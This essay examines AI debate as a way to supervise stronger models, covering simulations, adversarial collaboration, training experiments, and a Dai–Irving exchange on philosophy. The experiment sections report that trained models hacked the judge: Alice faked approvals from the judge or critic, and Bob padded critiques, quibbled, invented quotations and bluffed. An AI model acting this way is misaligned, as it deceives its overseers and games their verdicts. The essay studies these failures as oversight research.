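In *Debate Dynamics* (2012), Gregor Betz used computer simulations to study when argument brings people together and when it brings them closer to the truth. Each simulated debater accepts or rejects every sentence on a list, and the debaters introduce valid arguments that connect the sentences. A debater who accepts an argument's premises but rejects its conclusion has to move to the nearest position consistent with all the arguments so far.

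With 20 sentences, for example, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible positions. An argument with two premises rules out the one in eight positions that accept both premises and reject the conclusion. If every new argument removed an eighth of the remaining positions, about 1,000 would be left after 52 arguments and about one after 104. That fits Chalmers's observation that philosophers usually eliminate views in small pieces.

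In Betz's simulations, the debaters tended to move closer to each other and to the truth as arguments accumulated, but they usually needed a dense network of arguments to agree fully. They generally agreed sooner when they argued from premises their opponents already held. They approached the truth because a valid argument can never lead from truths to a falsehood, so the true position stays open as arguments rule out others. If two debaters agree early, while a thousand positions are still open, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

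Unlike real debaters, the simulated ones never make an invalid argument or reject a valid one, and they gain nothing by winning. In an AI debate, an obfuscated argument could eliminate the true position. The judge also hears only a handful of arguments, not a hundred, and must rely on the debaters to choose the ones that matter.

### Agreeing on the test first, or ending by rule

Scientists who disagree sometimes agree on a test before anyone knows the result, to make the result harder to deny. Daniel Kahneman called this adversarial collaboration. In 2010, he and Angus Deaton found that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and reported in 2023 that happiness kept rising with income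 for most people but levelled off among the unhappiest fifth or so.

The Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of consciousness and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a large part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how closely the parts of a system are connected, and in people the important connections are mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and the consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images.

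Each theory got some predictions right and some important ones wrong. Areas at the back of the brain did not stay synchronised as integrated information theory predicted. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front when an image disappeared, and the researchers generally didn't find one. Neither camp gave up its theory. A theory of consciousness makes predictions about the brain only with further assumptions, which its supporters can revise when a prediction fails. In the income dispute, by contrast, both sides accepted the data and disagreed about a pattern in it.

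Court rules determine when an appeal ends, and the loser must comply even if unpersuaded. In 1940, the US Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that schools could expel children who refused on religious grounds to salute the flag. Three years later it ruled the opposite way by six to three, after three justices had changed their minds and two new ones had joined. The first decision had been just as final as the second. Developers can likewise set the point at which an AI debate ends, which guarantees a verdict but doesn't ensure that it is accurate.

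### Training debaters on the verdicts

Until recently, researchers could mostly only guess whether verdicts in AI debate stay accurate when developers train on them. An early test, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), used reading questions with assigned sides, and the judge became more accurate as the debaters trained. In August 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, with colleagues at Google DeepMind, published a larger experiment in which one side wrote its own answers and the judge could see the whole problem.

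The researchers trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. One copy of the trained model, Alice, wrote a solution. Another copy, Bob, wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge then decided eight times whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six of the eight verdicts favoured her, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The judge never changed, and in these runs the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained Alice with no critic, and trained her directly on the true answers.

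| How the researchers trained Alice | Best accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| On the judge's verdicts, with no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the judge's approval rose |
| On the judge's verdicts after a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held up |
| On the true answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The judge could solve 66.7% of the new problems itself, so it was supervising a model that had become better than it was. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers, a small gain of about two percentage points. The researchers warn that their statistics overstate the certainty of this gain because they treated repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They think it matters more that accuracy held up, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't know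 when to stop training.

Without a critic, Alice learned to hack the judge. She added comments to her solutions that made it look as though the judge or Bob had already approved the work, and she declared some problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions impersonated someone in this way. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates, Alice mostly didn't develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts.

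In early runs without a word limit, Bob learned to write longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think this kind of judge hacking will probably happen unless developers restrict the players. A limit of up to 150 words prevented it, but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error.

The researchers had told Bob to confirm correct solutions. He often did early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded and instead quibbled over points such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. His reward fell whenever Alice's rose, and this affected his behavior more than the instruction did.

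In a separate test, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words. Bob began to invent quotations and bluff, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, her accuracy rose nearly to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. With that stronger judge, replies made no difference, much as in Elasky and colleagues' debates. So replies seem to help in training when the judge is weak, although Alice's were full of capital letters and accusations.

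Another test was less encouraging. The researchers used the true answers to reward Bob whenever he led the judge to the correct verdict, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge. He did learn to classify solutions well when he was rewarded only for that. This casts some doubt on the original claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because a debater who knows the truth may still be unable to convince the judge of it.

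Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a Qwen model and got a more mixed result. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. The DeepMind researchers think the results differed because the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, which led Wells and colleagues to limit its reasoning. That may be right, but the experiments differ in several ways, and nobody has isolated the cause.

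It is also unclear how much the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by having a model write 50 solutions to each problem and favouring those the judge rated highest. On programming problems, this selection reduced accuracy when the judge read only the solutions, and adding a critic prevented that. Selecting the most effective critiques in the same way brought no measurable further gain. At DeepMind, by contrast, an untrained critic did no better than no critic in preliminary runs. Long training puts much more pressure on a judge than picking the best of ten or twenty solutions does, and it gives a model time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia's main tests used only 28 problems, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

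*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to worry about even occasional mistakes by the judge. Earlier proofs mostly assumed that the debaters already know which arguments the judge will accept. In this model they have to learn it from verdicts. For any number d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least some constant times d × k mistakes if the judge is wrong k times. If d is 10 and the judge is wrong 20 times, that is on the order of 200 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, 20 wrong labels would add far fewer. These are worst cases, and real problems may be easier. The paper also constructs problems that rival debaters can never learn but cooperating ones can, presumably because a debater who wants to win has no reason to make arguments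 that teach the other side about the judge.

### What the safety case leaves out

The DeepMind researchers could measure accuracy because a program can check answers in mathematics. They expect debate to be harder in subjects without such answers, because a judge may not be able to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. The 2025 safety-case sketch from UK AISI sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a research agent trained by debate. It covers conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, such as how a piece of software should store its working data, but excludes questions that involve value judgements, where debate is hardest.

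The sketch requires the agent's answers to be correct nearly all the time. Convergence here means accurate verdicts, and doesn't require a field to agree on anything. Debate is compared with a hypothetical process, impractical to run, that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and put each line of argument to a human judge. Debate is supposed to reach the same answer by following one line. This helps only if the hypothetical process would reach the truth, which depends on the judgment of ordinary people.

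The researchers therefore need an assumption they call "good human input". Judges' random mistakes should cancel out over training, but systematic ones will not. The researchers suggest comparing people's judgments with known answers in subjects like mathematics, but admit that people who judge mathematics well may not judge other subjects well. They restrict the agent's questions partly because they expect people to be less biased about software than about morals. They still consider getting good human input one of the hardest parts of the case.

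When an argument is unstable, as many philosophical ones are, prover-estimator debate should return no answer. That is safer than giving a wrong answer, but it makes the method less useful. The early practical evidence is also discouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play this kind of debate and report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

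The restriction may also be hard to enforce. UK AISI's researchers want an advisory version of the system to help staff prioritise research, and it is difficult to say which of two safety projects matters more without judging which harms are worse.

### Wei Dai and Geoffrey Irving on philosophy

In the comments under UK AISI's post, Wei Dai and Geoffrey Irving argued about whether debate can avoid philosophy even with these restrictions. Irving is one of the inventors of AI debate, and the original debate paper partly inspired an essay Dai had written on how people do philosophy. Dai worried that debaters will ask a judge questions unlike any the judge has considered before. People usually deal with such questions by philosophising, which is slow. A hurried judge may get confused, or a debater may find a strange argument that works on the judge the way a jailbreak works on a chatbot.

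Irving broadly agreed that this could happen. He hoped to find protocols that report uncertainty when a debate strays too far from the questions on which people are reliable. Developers could also replace some human judgments with formal rules that people had already checked. Dai doubted that anyone could check such rules quickly. He said that formal theories of rational choice and prediction had looked good at first, but their flaws took much longer to find.

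Irving compared those theories to Newton's physics, which is wrong but works well over a wide range. Dai replied that we can't say exactly where the philosophical theories work, and that an AI system that used Newton's physics for every question would be in serious trouble, especially if it had adversaries. He also thought people easily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. His example was the split between analytic and continental philosophy, two traditions that have grown apart over the past century. If he is right, where an exchange ends depends partly on where it started, and agreement among the participants is weaker evidence that their conclusion is true.

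Irving answered that the debaters would only need to show the judge that the present theory doesn't cover the question, not teach a better one. He accepted that the AI systems might then have answers that people couldn't safely use. He thought this would be tolerable unless survival depended on perfect answers, as it might in a contest between rival AI systems. Another commenter thought the whole problem was separate from debate, because ethics and decision theory have no hidden right answers for a debate to find. On this view, people have to work out what they want by other means.

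The record of philosophy partly supports Irving's plan. "This theory doesn't cover this case" is a negative claim, and philosophers agree on negative claims more readily than on positive ones. But his comparison with physics is too favourable. Because astronomers could measure Mercury's orbit, they knew by 1859 that it didn't quite fit Newton's theory, more than fifty years before Einstein explained why. Philosophers usually have to rely on counterexamples, which persuade only people who share the intuition behind them. Gettier's counterexamples apparently still fail to persuade a quarter of philosophers.

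Irving's plan also needs a judge who will say when neither side has settled the question, and debaters who gain by admitting it. The DeepMind researchers allowed draws in some preliminary runs, and the results were no better than training without a critic. But mathematics problems have answers, so a draw on one is not quite what Irving had in mind. His idea still needs to be tested on questions that the judge's theories don't cover.
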